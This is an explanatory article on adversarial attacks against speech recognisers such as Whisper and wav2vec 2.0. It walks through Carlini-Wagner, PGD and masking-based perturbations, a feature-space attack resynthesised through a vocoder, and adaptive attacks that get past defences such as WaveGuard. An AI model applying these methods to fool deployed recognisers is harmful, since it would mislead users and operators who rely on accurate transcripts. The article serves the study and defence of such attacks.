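# Adversarial speech made by perturbing self-supervised features and resynthesising the audio

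## Speech recognisers, learned speech features and vocoders

A speech recogniser is a program that turns recorded speech into text, for uses such as dictation, video captions and spoken commands to digital assistants. An adversarial example for a recogniser is a recording that it transcribes wrongly although people hear it correctly. Most published attacks add faint, computed noise to the audio, and most defences try to remove or tolerate that noise. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead turns speech into a sequence of learned feature vectors, shifts the vectors slightly and generates new audio from them, so there is no separate layer of noise to remove. It joins a recogniser to an encoder, which computes the features, and a vocoder, which turns features back into sound.

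### From waveform to text

Digital speech is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second in this research. An English word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds on average (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026), or about 4,000 numbers. A recogniser has to shorten this input drastically, and its training data do not mark which stretch of sound corresponds to which letters.

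Whisper, an open model from OpenAI, starts from a spectrogram. As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe it, the program takes a 30-second segment and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over windows of 25 milliseconds, one window every 10 milliseconds. That makes 3,000 frames. Two convolutional layers (small filters that slide along the signal) halve the number to 1,500, and a stack of Transformer layers called the encoder turns these into vectors that each draw on the whole segment. A second stack, the decoder, then emits the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of each token depends on the audio X and on all the tokens before it:

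p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

The first few tokens are markers for the start of the transcript, the language, and whether the task is transcription or translation. OpenAI trained Whisper models with 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. The decoder is in effect a language model conditioned on sound, and it can output text that the sound does not support. During development, for example, Whisper models tended to output plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many of the training transcripts contained names.

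wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two encoders from Facebook's researchers, have no such decoder. To make a recogniser from one of them, researchers add a single output layer that gives a probability for every character at every frame, and train it with a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Jurafsky and Martin explain it with the word "dinner". If the most probable letters, frame by frame, are d i i n n n e r r, then merging the repeats gives "diner". CTC therefore adds a blank symbol to the alphabet. With the blank written as a dash, the sequence d i n n – n e r r becomes "dinner" once the program has merged repeats and then dropped blanks. Many such alignments lead to the same word, so the probability of a transcript Y is a sum over all of them:

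P(Y | X) = Σ ∏ₜ p(aₜ | X), summed over every alignment a₁, a₂, … that collapses to Y

Training a speech recogniser lowers −log P(Y | X), where X is the audio and Y is the correct transcript. CTC treats the outputs at different frames as independent given the audio, so a wrong letter at one frame does not affect the prediction at the next. In Whisper, a wrong token becomes part of the context for every token after it.

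### Counting errors

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with what the speaker said, using as few edits as possible, and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. With N words spoken,

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

If the reference sentence is "the train leaves at noon", a recogniser that returns "the rain leaves noon" has made one substitution and one deletion in five words, a WER of 40%. A recogniser that returns "the rain it leaves us all at the new moon" has made two substitutions and five insertions, a WER of 140%. WER has no upper limit because the recogniser can insert any number of words while N stays fixed. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, an attack by Olivier and Raj (2022) raised the WER of the smallest English-only Whisper model from 3.4% to 115%. For Mandarin, researchers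 usually report the character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters.

Scoring programs normally standardise spelling, contractions and numerals before they count errors, which affects how well these numbers compare across papers. Radford and colleagues found that this step alone reduced WER by up to half on some datasets. WER also gives every word the same weight, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the", and a transcript with a WER of 30% can preserve the message or reverse it.

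A recogniser's error rate before an attack also matters. Jurafsky and Martin report that the best systems of 2023–24 had a word error rate of 1.4% on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties. Researchers test many attacks on LibriSpeech, where a recogniser that isn't under attack is close to its lowest error rate.

### Features learned from unlabelled speech

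Self-supervised training uses untranscribed recordings, which are cheaper than transcribed ones. It hides parts of a recording from a network and trains the network to predict them from the rest. To do this well, the network has to represent both the sounds and the order in which they tend to occur in speech.

In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski, Zhou and colleagues set the hidden part as a multiple-choice question. Seven convolutional layers first reduce the waveform by a factor of 320, which gives one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound. The training procedure then masks about 49% of these vectors, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, longer than a typical word. At each masked position t, the Transformer's output cₜ has to match the true vector qₜ (rounded to an entry in a learned codebook) better than it matches 100 distractors:

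loss = −log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(cₜ, q̃)/κ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, κ is a constant, and the sum runs over the true vector and the distractors. The distractors come from the same recording as the true vector, so they share its speaker and microphone, and the network has to pick out the true vector mainly by what the speaker was saying at that moment. After training this way on 53,200 hours of unlabelled audio, ten minutes of transcribed speech and a separate language model were enough to reach a WER of 4.8% on clean LibriSpeech.

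*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaces the multiple-choice task with label prediction. It uses k-means, a simple algorithm, to sort short frames of sound into 100 clusters, and trains the network to predict the cluster of each masked frame. It then clusters the trained network's own features into 500 groups and trains again on these better labels. The clusters correspond only roughly to speech sounds, but Hsu and colleagues argue that this does little harm as long as the labels are consistent.

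*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's task but mixes noise or a second speaker into a fifth of the training utterances. The labels still come from the original speech, so the network can predict them only if its features separate the main speaker from everything else.

| Encoder (Large version) | Predicted at masked frames | Unlabelled speech | Vector per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
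| wav2vec 2.0 | the true vector among 100 distractors | 53,200 hours | 1,024 numbers |
| HuBERT | a cluster label | 60,000 hours | 1,024 numbers |
| WavLM | the cluster label of the original speech, with noise or another voice sometimes mixed in | 94,000 hours | 1,024 numbers |

All three produce about 50 frames a second. The smaller Base versions use 768 numbers per frame, and the largest HuBERT uses 1,280. At 1,024 numbers per frame, one second of speech has 51,200 feature values, compared with 16,000 values in the waveform, so the features rearrange the sound rather than compress it.

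Different layers encode different information about speech. Chen and colleagues trained small models for a range of speech tasks on a weighted mix of WavLM's layers. In the Large model, the weight fell mostly on the top layers for tasks about content and on the middle layers for tasks about the speaker's identity.

### From features back to sound

A vocoder runs in the other direction. HiFi-GAN, by Kong, Kim and Bae (2020), in *HiFi-GAN*, takes a spectrogram and stretches it through successive layers until there is one value for every audio sample. The spectrogram lacks much of the fine detail of a waveform, and the network learns to supply it from two sets of discriminators, networks that try to tell generated audio from real recordings. One set looks at every second, third, fifth, seventh or eleventh sample, which exposes faults in the periodic structure of voiced sounds. The other looks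 at the waveform at full resolution and in two smoothed versions. The generator's training loss combines three terms:

L = L_adv + 2 · L_fm + 45 · L_mel

L_adv falls as the discriminators classify more generated audio as real, L_fm compares the discriminators' internal activations on generated and real audio, and L_mel is the distance between the spectrograms of the two. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between networks, not to attacks.) On a five-point scale, listeners rated the generated speech 4.36 and real recordings 4.45. HiFi-GAN takes no random input, so the same features always produce the same waveform. An attacker needs to calculate how a small change in the features would change each audio sample, which is possible because every step is differentiable.

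Work on voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words, linked HiFi-GAN to WavLM. In *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors*, Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper (2023) adapted HiFi-GAN to accept WavLM's 1,024-number vectors. Their method, kNN-VC, computes WavLM features for the source recording and for a few minutes of the target speaker, replaces each source frame with the average of the four most similar target frames, and passes the result to the adapted HiFi-GAN. This works because frames with similar features tend to carry the same speech sound, whoever is speaking.

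Baas and colleagues first tried layers 22 and 24 of WavLM-Large, which do well at identifying speech sounds, but the output had poor pitch and loudness. Layer 6 kept the pitch, rhythm and character of the voice, along with enough phonetic detail to preserve the words. Neighbouring frames in the converted sequence also did not fit together smoothly, because they came from different moments of the target's speech. Baas and colleagues therefore trained the vocoder on sequences assembled in the same way, with the original recording as the correct output, and this lowered the error rate.

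Whisper transcribed the converted speech with a WER of 7.36%, against 5.96% for real recordings, and listeners rated its naturalness 4.03 against 4.24. So a vocoder can produce natural, intelligible speech from a feature sequence that no encoder computed from a recording. These scores may not hold for an attack, because averages of real frames stay close to real speech, whereas an attacker pushes the features in whatever direction causes errors.

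The approach remains in use. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), on systems that disguise a speaker's identity, lists two teams that built on kNN-VC with WavLM and HiFi-GAN. In *One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space*, Selitskiy (2026) trained a small network to approximate the nearest-neighbour step and achieved a substantially lower word error rate than the original.

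### Adversarial examples

In its original form, an adversarial example is x + δ, where x is a waveform and δ is a perturbation, a small change to each of its samples. The perturbation is small enough that the recording still sounds like x to a person, but it changes the recogniser's transcript. Defining "small enough" for speech is itself a problem.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed how much control over the transcript this gives. The best earlier attack of the kind could only steer a recogniser towards phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner picked an arbitrary phrase t and searched for a perturbation that would make DeepSpeech, a recogniser with a CTC output, return it:

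minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ relative to x at most τ

The first term keeps the perturbation quiet, the second falls as transcript t becomes more probable, and c sets the balance between them. Each time the search succeeded, they lowered τ and resumed, until it found no solution. They tried ten wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time. The mean perturbation level was −31 decibels, so its peak amplitude was about one thirty-fifth of the speech's. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences and output no text for speech.

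A refined loss lowered the mean perturbation to −38 decibels, but these perturbations worked reliably only when DeepSpeech took the most probable letter at each frame. When it searched over several candidate transcripts, the output often came close to t without matching it. Carlini and Wagner fed the files directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between.

Later work mostly uses a more general procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied on image classifiers. It repeats three steps:

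1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each audio sample, the direction of change that raises the loss.
2. Move every sample a fixed distance α in that direction.
3. If the result has left the set of allowed inputs around x, replace it with the nearest point inside the set (the projection, Π).

The PGD update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where y is the correct output. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better within the same set of allowed changes. Even if that holds for speech, a model that withstands PGD within the set is not guaranteed to withstand changes outside it.

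As written, the procedure is untargeted, since it raises the loss on the correct transcript without aiming for a particular wrong one. A targeted attack lowers the loss on a transcript that the attacker has chosen, which is harder. Olivier and Raj ran both kinds on Whisper. Their untargeted perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, with an amplitude about one hundredth that of the speech, raised the WER of the largest model from 1.6% to 34.1%. White noise as strong as the speech raised it to 32.6%. Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise is therefore a poor guide to its tolerance of noise that an attacker has computed. Their targeted attack, a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's, produced the exact chosen sentence for 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the model, though they tested only 17 recordings.

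All of these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the target's internals, but can optimise on a surrogate, a different model whose internals are accessible, and rely on the result transferring to the target.

An attacker can have partial access to a recogniser, since many are built on the same public encoders, wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. In *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker the encoder but not the recogniser on top of it, and perturbed the waveform to move the encoder's features as far as possible. On recordings that a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 had transcribed perfectly, this raised WER to 19.2%, more than three times the 5.5% reached when the attacker had only HuBERT. Random noise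 of similar strength produced 0.5%. The test used only 100 recordings in each of three runs. Liao and colleagues assume an attacker with less access, who has full access to a public Whisper model as a surrogate but none to the target. They also add the perturbation to the features, so the adversarial recording is V(E(x) + δ) instead of x + δ, where E is the WavLM encoder and V the vocoder.

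## What counts as a small change to speech

An attack on a speech recogniser needs a limit on how far it may change the input, because otherwise the attacker could swap in a recording of another sentence. This limit, called the perturbation budget, specifies a space, such as audio samples or learned features, and a way to measure changes in it. Researchers have used several measures for speech, and a change that is small by one can be large by another.

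### Limits on the samples

The simplest measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single sample:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, over all samples i

Audio programs usually scale samples to between −1 and 1. On that scale, a typical budget is 0.02, which Liao and colleagues used for PGD when they compared it with their own attack. The waveforms within the budget form a "ball" around x, and adversarial training typically uses examples from such a ball.

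A fixed ℓ∞ budget takes no account of how loud the speech is. A perturbation of 0.02 lies 28 decibels below the peak of a recording that reaches 0.5, but only 8 decibels below the peak of one that reaches 0.05. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the two instead:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) decibels

Here ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, and a higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. The attacks in *TransferBreaker* (2026) had an SNR budget of 27 decibels, so the perturbation had about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech. A listener might still hear it as a faint hiss in the pauses between words, which a single SNR for the whole recording does not show.

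In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested how well such limits match hearing. Researchers working on speech had previously accepted perturbations whose peak was at least 32 decibels below that of the speech. Vadillo and Santana computed perturbations for one-word commands, and about 90% or more of the recordings of each command met this limit. Eighteen listeners then heard the original, the altered version and one of the two again, and said which it was. They were right (guessing would give 50%) 97% of the time for quiet recordings, 92% for medium ones and 56% for loud ones. In the near-silence around each word, the perturbation's average level was often less than 20 decibels below the background.

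### Hiding the noise under the speech

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, which audio compression also exploits. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, replaced the limit on samples with a limit based on masking. Their program first calculates what the original recording can hide:

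1. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and measures the power at each frequency k, in decibels.
2. It finds the maskers: peaks that are audible in a quiet room and are the strongest within a narrow band around them.
3. It draws a curve around each masker, below which other sounds are inaudible, and combines the curves with the threshold of hearing in quiet. The result is the masking threshold θₓ(k).

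The perturbation should stay below θₓ(k) in every window. With p_δ(k) for its power, on the same scale as the threshold, the penalty is the average excess:

ℓ_θ = average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0)

Power below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty ℓ_θ. The attack minimises the recogniser's loss on the attacker's chosen sentence plus α · ℓ_θ. Minimising both terms from the start worked poorly, so Qin and colleagues first found a quiet perturbation under an ordinary ℓ∞ limit. They then replaced that limit with the penalty, raising α whenever the attack succeeded and lowering it when the attack kept failing. Google's Lingvo recogniser returned the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings.

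Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online, who heard noise in 19% of the original recordings, 23% of the masked examples and 66% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When the listeners compared an original recording with a second file, they called the two identical 85% of the time if the second file was the same recording, 76% if it was the masked version and 24% if it was Carlini and Wagner's version. These masked examples were fed directly to the recogniser, but when Qin and colleagues made masked examples that also survived simulated room echoes, listeners heard noise in 83% of them.

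Other listeners have noticed the changes more often. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 mostly young participants rated 82% of original recordings as clean but only 36% of masked ones. Online studies also don't control for headphones or background noise. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that claiming a change is imperceptible requires listening tests in a soundproof chamber, and uses its own online study only to test whether the audio is plausible.

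Masking can also reverse a ranking by SNR. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked the same 100 recordings with and without a masking penalty. The penalty lowered the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 decibels, so the perturbation had more than twice the power. Yet the estimated quality rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on PESQ, a program that compares a recording with its original and scores it on a scale up to 4.5.

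### Measuring the result instead of the noise

A feature distance compares the output of an encoder E on the two recordings:

d(x, x′) = ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖

Evidence from music suggests that the distance between features matches hearing better than signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked 200 volunteers which of two altered clips sounded closer to the original. The rank correlation with these judgements (0 for no relation, 1 for the same order) was 0.26 for SNR and 0.44 for the distance between features from MERT, a music encoder. It rose to 0.65 when Liu and colleagues trained a further network on altered clips, but they tested that network on the same six kinds of alteration it was trained on.

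The change in an encoder's features may not match the change a listener hears. Wu and colleagues' attack on wav2vec 2.0 worked because faint noise could move the model's features a long way. Feature limits can also apply at different stages. Liao and colleagues' budget, ρ, limits the change to the features that go into the vocoder, but not the distance between the features of the original audio and those of the finished audio.

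Quality predictors are networks that estimate the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating that listeners would give on a scale from 1 to 5. Three are common in this research:

- DNSMOS, whose developers built it to evaluate programs that suppress noise.
- NISQA, which predicts several aspects of speech quality as well as an overall score.
- UTMOS, an entry in a 2022 contest to predict ratings of synthetic speech.

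None of these predictors needs the original recording, which makes them convenient for generated audio, but a clear recording of the wrong sentence can score well. An attacker can also target the predictor itself. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) altered recordings to shift a predictor's scores for speech, background and overall quality. Adversarial training cut the shifts to less than half their original size.

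The last measure is whether people still transcribe the recording correctly. It comes closest to the definition of an adversarial example, but it is also the loosest measure because it allows audible changes. Vadillo and Santana's listeners could often hear the alteration, but misidentified only 4 of 106 altered commands. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) aims for audio that people can use normally, and compares the noise in it to the noise of a café or a street.

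### Hard cases

Take a pure tone of amplitude 0.1 and a copy whose phase is 60° ahead, so that each wave arrives a sixth of a cycle earlier. At any moment the two differ by

0.1 · sin(θ + 60°) − 0.1 · sin θ = 2 × 0.1 × sin 30° × cos(θ + 30°) = 0.1 · cos(θ + 30°)

The difference reaches 0.1, five times the budget of 0.02. It is as strong as the tone itself, so the SNR is 0 decibels. Yet the two tones sound alike, because a listener hears the frequency and strength of a steady tone and not the point in its cycle at which it starts. The same calculation for other changes to the tone gives:

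| Change to a tone of amplitude 0.1 | Largest difference | SNR | What a listener hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase shift of 60° | 0.1 | 0 dB | the same tone |
| Every sample changes sign | 0.2 | −6 dB | the same tone |
| Delay of one sample (1,000 Hz tone) | 0.04 | 8 dB | the same tone, 0.06 milliseconds later |
| Random addition of +0.02 or −0.02 to each sample | 0.02 | 11 dB | the tone with a hiss |

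The hiss is the smallest change by both measures, but it is the only one a person would notice. Accounting for masking does not help here. The difference between the original tone and the shifted one is itself a tone of the same frequency and strength as the original, well above the masking threshold, so Qin and colleagues' penalty would be large. They assume that the listener hears the perturbation as a second sound alongside the original, but here the two add up to a single tone.

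Speech is a mixture of many such components, and changing their phases relative to one another can be audible, so the example does not apply to every phase change. But delaying a recording or flipping its sign never changes how it sounds. Audio can therefore sound unchanged and still lie far outside the ball used for waveform defences. This does not in itself cause errors. Whisper's spectrogram records energy and mostly discards phase, so shifting a steady tone by 60° barely changes its input.

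A vocoder copy, V(E(x)), has the same problem even before an attack. HiFi-GAN's training loss does not compare the output with the original sample by sample, so the copy can sound right while its waveform is out of step with the recording's. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measured a similar effect on audio rebuilt from spectrograms. With the original phase, the copies had an SNR above 90 decibels. Estimating the phase instead lowered the mean SNR to 8.7 decibels, even without any perturbation. Part of that loss was audible noise, but SNR does not distinguish noise from harmless phase differences.

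Quality metrics can understate a change when an attack adds an audible prefix. Muting Whisper, an attack in Liao and colleagues' comparison, puts 0.64 seconds of computed sound before the speech and leaves the speech unchanged. The attacked files scored 3.01 on DNSMOS, 3.64 on NISQA and 3.73 on UTMOS, against 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76 for clean recordings. A person may well notice the prefix, because there is no speech at that point to mask it. SNR is no better a guide, because doubling the length of the speech that follows adds about 3 decibels without changing how the prefix sounds.

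Changes to prosody, the pitch and rhythm of speech, defeat most of the measures. If a speaker talks slightly more slowly, the samples soon stop lining up, and the difference between the two recordings becomes as large as the speech. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, asked 30 volunteers to rate how similar the speaker sounded in original and altered clips. They then calculated rank correlations between the ratings and several measures:

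| Measure | Added noise | Altered pitch and rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ norm of the change | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| ℓ∞ norm of the change | −0.92 | −0.01 |
| SNR | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Model trained by Duan and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.91 |

If the two norms are good measures, their correlations should be near −1, since a larger change should lower the rating. Ranking noisy clips by either norm gave almost the same order as the volunteers' ratings, but the norms were useless for altered pitch and rhythm. Duan and colleagues suggest that NISQA did poorly because its training data lacked such changes. Each column is based on only 30 clips, and some of the changes were extreme, such as a shift of two octaves.

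### Unrestricted examples and natural speech

One response is to drop the distance limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders submit a program that tells birds from bicycles and attackers submit any image they like. An attack succeeds if every human judge gives the image one label and the program confidently gives it the other. The program may decline to answer, but it has to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly. The equivalent attack on a speech recogniser would be any recording that people transcribe correctly and the recogniser does not.

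This definition admits obviously distorted recordings, provided that people can still make out the words. Many attackers therefore try to meet a narrower standard by staying on the manifold of natural speech. Almost every possible list of 16,000 numbers is noise when played as a second of audio. The manifold is the tiny fraction of lists that sound like speech, and changing the voice, pitch or pace of a recording can move it from one point on the manifold to another. Added noise generally moves a recording off the manifold, whereas a vocoder trained on speech tends to produce audio close to it, at least while the vocoder's input resembles the features of real speech.

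The objection is that "natural" has no agreed measure, so an attacker can pick whichever score makes the attack look best. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* describes one proposal, which defines naturalness as closeness to a prototypical human voice. By that standard, a real person's unusual voice is less natural than a good clone of an ordinary one. People also judge some AI-generated faces to be human more often than they do photographs of real faces, so a high rating doesn't show that something resembles real data. In the University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai*, Vadillo expects different kinds of audio to need different measures.

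But the same objection applies to norms. The 32-decibel limit was exact and easy to check, yet listeners could still hear most of the perturbations in quiet recordings that met it. An attack can show that a defence fails even if the audio sounds unnatural, as long as people transcribe it correctly and the recogniser does not. Naturalness matters for the further claim that nobody would notice the attack.

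*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test that further claim for images. People rate how modified each image looks, and the average rating for attacked images must be within a tolerance Δ, set at 0.2, of the average for unmodified images from the same source. Attacked images are thus compared with the source material, flaws included, rather than with an ideal of realism. The definition also covers attacks that limit changes in a learned feature space but not changes to the pixels, just as a feature-vocoder attack sets no limit on changes to the audio samples. In a study with 346 participants, all six attacks tested failed to pass as unmodified. Three of them used diffusion models, which generate realistic images, so using a generator did not ensure a natural-looking result.

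## Defences built against added noise

Most published defences for speech models are designed for attacks of the form x + δ, where x is a recording and δ is a small perturbation. Some train the model to tolerate δ, some try to remove it before the recording reaches the model, and some only detect it. All of them rely on a property that δ has and speech lacks, such as small size or fragility, so an attack without that property may evade them.

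### Training on attacked speech

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that give a low average loss on clean recordings. Mądry and colleagues minimised the loss after the worst change that an attacker could make:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here f_θ is the model, y the correct output and ε the perturbation budget. Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical, so PGD approximates it. For each batch of recordings, training runs several PGD steps against the current model, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed recordings. Each adjustment changes which perturbations raise the loss most, so the next batch needs a new attack against the updated model.

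Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation, because ten PGD steps add ten forward and backward passes through the model to every update. Olivier and Raj (2021) pointed out in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that strong attacks also take much longer to compute on a recogniser than on a classifier, and that few researchers had tried adversarial training on recognisers by then. The example they cited, from 2018, used an attack with a single gradient step, which gives much weaker protection than PGD.

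In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial training on a smaller task, as a comparison for their own defence, AudioPure. They trained a classifier on one-second recordings of the ten spoken digits, using ten PGD steps and a budget of 0.002, a tenth of the 0.02 typical elsewhere. A 100-step PGD attack within the same budget cut an unprotected classifier's accuracy from 100% to 1%, but left the adversarially trained one at 71%.

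They then replaced the limit on each sample with a limit of 0.253 on the ℓ₂ norm, which is the norm of a perturbation that changes all 16,000 samples by 0.002. The attacker therefore had the same total energy as before but could concentrate it on part of the recording. This change alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by six percentage points, to 65%.

A common objection to adversarial training is that defenders don't know in advance which attack they will face. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) raised it in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, calling adversarial training sensitive to the specific attack algorithm. The digit results support a narrower version of this objection. The trained classifier kept 92% accuracy against FAKEBOB, which was absent from its training and estimates gradients by querying the model. FAKEBOB is a weaker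 attack than PGD, but the result suggests that the search method matters less than the set of changes the attacker may make.

### Filtering

A low-pass filter weakens high frequencies. As a defence it relies on the fact that most of the information in speech sits lower down, while part of δ may not. The Butterworth filter, a common design, multiplies the amplitude of each frequency f by

|H(f)| = 1 / √(1 + (f / f_c)^(2n))

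where f_c is the cut-off frequency and n, the order, sets how steeply the filter falls off. With n = 5 and a cut-off of 6,500 Hz, it leaves a component at 4,000 Hz almost unchanged and reduces one at 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency that 16,000 samples per second can represent, to a third.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested this filter on Whisper's smallest English-only model. Their attack was a quieter version of the Muting Whisper prefix, with samples of at most 0.005. They scored the filter by how much the prefix changed the output with the filter in place, divided by how much it changed the output without it. The prefix lost the most power with a cut-off between 6,500 and 7,000 Hz, so much of its effect seems to have depended on a narrow band at the top of the spectrum. Mu-law compression, a telephone standard that stores loud sounds more coarsely than quiet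 ones, had no effect.

The attacker who made the prefix in this test did not expect a filter, and filtering is almost useless against one who does. A filter is a linear operation, so gradients pass through it easily and PGD can move the perturbation into the frequencies that remain. In the digit experiment, the attacks took each defence into account, and low-pass filtering left the classifier with 5% accuracy after ten PGD steps and 1% after fifty, the same as with no defence. Band-pass filtering, downsampling and two kinds of smoothing did no better.

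### Comparing transcripts

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, gave up on repairing the audio and used the same kind of processing to detect attacks. Their hypothesis was that a recogniser's output on an adversarial example is unstable, because the perturbation works only in its exact form, whereas ordinary speech survives mild distortion. WaveGuard has three steps:

1. The recogniser C transcribes the recording x.
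2. A transformation g alters the recording, and the recogniser transcribes the result.
3. If the character error rate between C(x) and C(g(x)) exceeds a threshold t, WaveGuard marks x as adversarial.

The five transformations Hussain and colleagues tried included three simple ones: rounding each sample to 6 bits, reducing the sampling rate to 6,000 samples per second and restoring it, and weakening very low and very high frequencies. Another computes a mel spectrogram, which records energy in bands spaced roughly as hearing separates them, and rebuilds the waveform from it. Since the spectrogram contains no phase, the program has to estimate it.

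The fifth, linear predictive coding (LPC), models each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it plus an excitation e, which stands for the sound source in the throat:

x(n) = a₁x(n − 1) + … + a₂₀x(n − 20) + e(n)

The weights a₁ to a₂₀ describe the shape of the vocal tract over a 25-millisecond window. The program keeps the weights and replaces the excitation with random noise, which makes the speech sound whispered but preserves the words.

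The WaveGuard test used four attacks and 100 recordings of volunteers' speech from Common Voice. Carlini and Wagner's attack and a universal perturbation (one fixed noise that disrupts any recording) targeted DeepSpeech. Two attacks by Qin and colleagues, one with a masking limit and one able to withstand simulated room echoes, targeted Lingvo. WaveGuard classified 95% to 100% of recordings correctly for the three targeted attacks, depending on the transformation, but only 83% to 92% for the universal perturbation. A targeted attack replaces the sentence, so the transcripts from before and after the transformation have little in common once the transformation breaks the attack. The universal perturbation only garbles the original words, so the two transcripts remain more alike.

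WaveGuard can detect an adversarial example even when the transformation fails to recover the original words. One example with the masking limit made Lingvo return "hey google", but after four of the five transformations Lingvo returned the original sentence, "this is no place for you". The examples that could withstand echoes usually turned into nonsense, but WaveGuard still caught them because the nonsense also differed from the attacker's sentence.

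Hussain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The new attack minimised two losses so that both x + δ and g(x + δ) would be transcribed as the chosen sentence. The table shows the average peak of the perturbations that reduced each detector's performance to chance or below, on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767.

| Transformation | Peak of the perturbation | Level relative to the speech |
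|---|---|---|
| None (undefended DeepSpeech) | 81 | −45 dB |
| Weakening low and high frequencies | 92 | −44 dB |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −37 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −33 dB |
| LPC | 2,167 | −17 dB |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 2,461 | −15 dB |

The attacker needed little or no extra audible noise to get past the simple transformations. The other two, the mel spectrogram and LPC, were much harder to pass. With a peak limit of 500, WaveGuard still classified 95.5% of recordings correctly with the mel spectrogram and 86% with LPC. To survive these two transformations, a perturbation has to change the spectrum or the apparent shape of the vocal tract, which is hard to do with quiet added noise. Changes that a vocoder makes to the speech itself may survive more easily.

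### Adding noise and voting

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had formalised for classifiers in 2019, fights computed noise with random noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that the original classifier f would give most often if someone added fresh noise each time:

g(x) = the label k with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = k), where η is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

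If σ is large compared with the perturbation, the noisy versions of x and x + δ are nearly the same collection of sounds, so the most common label rarely changes. In practice, a program classifies a number of noisy copies and takes a majority vote.

The vote fails for sentences because noisy copies of a recording rarely produce the same transcript. Olivier and Raj typically got 100 different transcripts when they ran a recogniser on 100 noisy copies. They solved this with ROVER, a 1997 program for combining the outputs of several recognisers. It aligns the transcripts and votes on each word separately. For example, if three noisy copies give "the rain leaves at noon", "the train leaves at moon" and "the train leads at noon", every transcript contains an error, but the vote yields "the train leaves at noon".

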